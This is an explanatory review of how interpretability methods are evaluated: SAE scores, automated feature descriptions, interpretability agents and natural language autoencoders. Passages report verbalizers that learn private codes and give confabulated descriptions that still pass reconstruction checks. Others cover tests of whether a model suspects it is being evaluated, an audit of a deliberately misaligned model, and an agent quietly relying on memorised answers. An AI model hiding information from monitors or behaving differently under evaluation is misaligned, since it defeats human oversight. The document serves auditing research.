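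The best dictionary size can depend on which of the two new scores is used. On the bird images, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Part of the improvement in matching is due to chance, since even an untrained SAE matches more labels when it has more latents. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score to correct for this, but the two scores still favor different sizes. *SAEBench* found a related trade-off in language models. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better in every design, but in all except Matryoshka they also had more *absorption*, where a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

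Linear probes on the same activations identified the labeled attributes much better than any SAE did. The vision models therefore held a good deal of information about these attributes that the SAEs had not isolated in a few latents. The labels could still contribute to a poor match, because the model may use different categories from people.

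## Scoring written descriptions of what a feature does

People can label only a small fraction of the latents in a dictionary of tens of thousands, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one. They score each description by how well it predicts when the latent is active.

### From examples to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a large collection of text and record where the latent is active.
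2. Give an *explainer*, usually a large language model, the passages with the strongest activity and ask for a short description, such as "the color black".
3. Give a *scorer*, also a language model, the description and some other passages, and ask where the latent will be active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the last two steps. Three versions are common, and each can miss a different error.

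| Score | What the scorer predicts | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the latent is at each token | The predicted activity is twice the real activity everywhere |
| Detection | Which passages activate the latent | The description fits the passage but not the word that matters |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage are the active ones | The description is wrong but still fits the marked tokens better than others |

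Simulation uses the correlation between predicted and real activity, which doesn't change if every prediction doubles. Detection and fuzzing use AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Detection is especially lenient when the contrast passages are random. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "plaintiff" and its description is "legal text". Few random passages are about law, so the scorer will be right nearly every time. Legal passages without the word "plaintiff" would show that the description is too broad.

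*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* includes a latent that shows how fuzzing can miss an error. The latent's examples are all names such as Kreber and Kreiger, but the explainer described it as words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or renewal. This description scored 0.961, probably because the letters "re" occur in the correctly marked tokens.

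### Descriptions without effects

None of these scores measures what a latent does to the model's output. Suppose two latents are both active on the word "not". One reverses the model's classification of a film review, and the other has no effect on later layers. Their activity is identical, so the same description gets the same score for both.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) add that a predictive test can't distinguish what a latent responds to from something that merely accompanies it. A description of the latter may fail on new data. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing information by tracing which earlier tokens caused a latent's activity and which output tokens it influenced. The explainer then describes those tokens instead of searching whole passages for a pattern.

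If a feature responds to "plaintiff", and that word occurs only in American court rulings in the chosen corpus, the description "American court rulings" will score well even on passages the explainer never saw. The explainer and scorer can also share assumptions. When one model fills both roles, it may misread a vague description the same way both times. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash for both roles by default, and the study of random transformers used one Llama model for both.

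### Latents from transformers that learned nothing

For that study, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained weights that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- the model as it was before training;
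- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's vector.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored their descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Detection gave similar results. The averages appear only in graphs, but the paper prints scores for some individual latents. Those from the largest trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and several from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

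The control shows that fuzzing can detect latents whose activity is unrelated to the text. But a latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe, even in a random transformer. In one such model, a latent was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones, and only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The average score doesn't show this difference, so they recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract a latent is. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

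### Which scores are stable

A score can't be trusted to rank latents if it changes whenever someone repeats the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to 267 latents per condition. They changed the random sample of active passages, the corpus, the explainer or the wording of the description, one at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

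ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within each latent's repeated scores)

An ICC near 1 means the same latents score high every time. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
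|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores are stable when only the wording changes, and detection scores are also fairly stable with a new explainer. No score is stable across samples or corpora. With a new sample from the same corpus, the ten latents that scored highest on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

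Some instability across corpora may be real, since a latent for computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But rankings also changed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing. A low ICC can also mean that the latents differ little in quality, because ICC depends on how large those differences are relative to the noise.

Average scores were steadier than rankings. Across four corpora, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, though its mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The random-transformer result relies on averages and also appears with detection, so the fact that fuzzing is unstable for single latents is not a strong reason to dismiss that result.

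Van der Ben and colleagues warn against using these scores to compare dictionary designs across papers. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Much of the sampling noise should average out over enough latents, so comparing designs with the same corpus and explainer is safer than it looks from those percentages. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one scorer, and they point out that a stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

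### Agents that reproduce published findings

Some systems now choose and run experiments before they write a description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on Claude Opus 4.1. The system can patch activations, inspect what attention heads attend to and write its own test sentences. It then groups components that seem to have the same role.

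The agent was given the components from six published circuit analyses, including two of IOI, and GPT-5 matched each of its explanations to one of the published roles. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass.

Agreement with a published finding is weak evidence if the finding is doubtful. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

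Memorization is also a problem, because Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit by number and describe their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 showed signs of remembering the circuit too, so the agent and its judge may both have relied on the original paper. This was easy to miss because Claude usually avoided the paper's terms and didn't say that it recognized the task.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. Memory alone therefore can't explain the performance, but the steady accuracy below that level could come from memory or from patterns still detectable in the mixed results.

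Their alternative doesn't use published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They define the distance between two heads as

distance = ½ · ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, compares the outputs before and after a swap. The KQ swap exchanges the weights that determine where the heads attend, and the OV swap exchanges the weights that determine what they write. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, then measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

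Across five tasks, random groups averaged scores between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones.

The swap test doesn't rely on the judge's memory, but it evaluates only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look alike whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

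### Translating a whole activation into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) translates a whole activation into a few short paragraphs without using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed it at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into text, and another, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers.

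The developers first train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on Claude-written summaries of text. They then reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor's activation is close to the original. The main score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is also used for sparse autoencoders, but here text takes the place of latents. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Because training directly reduces the reconstruction error, which determines FVE, the method is optimized for the score used to judge it.

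### How a false description can rebuild an activation

Suppose a verbalizer describes every text about cats as a text about dogs, and vice versa. The reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly from false descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. To keep the text readable, they rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for moving too far from their style.

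*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers started an NLA's training with false summaries written by Claude. Although 99.3% of the resulting NLA's claims were implausible, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from ordinary summaries. As the ordinary NLA's reconstruction improved, its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

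The false summaries still contained some truth, since Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, scored 0.67. A little accurate information may therefore be enough to rebuild much of the activation, even when the details around it are invented.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims in a released NLA's descriptions with false ones. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present.

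In small artificial settings where the truth was known, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false words that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. They appeared in all five runs with standard training. An independently trained reconstructor given the same text showed little of this dependence on the codes but still depended on the true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code in the exact wording. But a paraphrase of a false claim is still false, so this test can't show that the descriptions are true.

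Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for activations of length 1, the smallest possible average error for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that could have produced it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gains nothing by providing it.

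### More informative and less accurate

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models and found that the text became more useful for reconstruction but less accurate. As reconstruction improved, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, although two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs.

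These checks test claims against the input text, so they don't settle whether a claim is true of the activation. The activation might encode a prediction of a word that hasn't appeared yet, and the checks could mark a correct description of that prediction as unsupported.

To test whether NLA descriptions were useful, Lek and colleagues gave a separate language model a question and a description, without the original text. They compared the right description with one from a very similar text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". At the start of this training, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other did. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio rose to between three and eleven. The ordinary training score doesn't include this comparison because, as *On the Monitorability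 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, it uses one target activation and never a set of candidates.

Lek and colleagues also changed the training so that the reconstructor must use the description to help remove noise from an activation. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" then becomes useful because it rules out candidates that the noisy activation alone does not. This version kept substantial gains in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

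### What the developers checked independently

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions by using them to steer the model, as well as by measuring reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, its NLA descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

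In another test, researchers edited descriptions to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld object that the added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new instruction. The test shows that the edited text can influence the model, but not that the original description correctly identified a belief.

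A case involving training data is more convincing because the descriptions led to a prediction that could be tested outside the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the users as foreign speakers. The researchers therefore looked for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, and found them.

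The developers also tested whether NLAs reveal that a model suspects it is being evaluated. Mentions of evaluation became less frequent, or stayed the same, when prompts were more realistic, and they changed as expected when the developers steered the model. Šekrst and Geld argue that a representation of artificial-looking prompts could produce the same results even if the model had no belief about being tested.

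In an auditing exercise, AI agents with an NLA were more likely than agents without one to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and they could do so without access to its training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation. Its descriptions are still useful for an audit, but the agents' success is weaker evidence that a description accurately reports what a particular activation contains.

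The developers recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and not trusting single details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports their accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA: 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for other details.

### Whether the text adds anything to the transcript

Many of the developers' numerical tests rely on facts that a language model could work out by reading the original input, as the developers acknowledge. A stronger test compares the NLA's descriptions with that input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports such a test, in which Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate with NLA descriptions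 than with the text itself. The descriptions therefore provided information that the model could not reliably report when asked directly.

The advantage depends on the reader, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools gave no advantage over the transcript for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior.

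All of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, scores fell on two tasks, identifying a book's period and revealing the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Someone who used FVE to decide when to stop training would have chosen a later version that was worse at both tasks.
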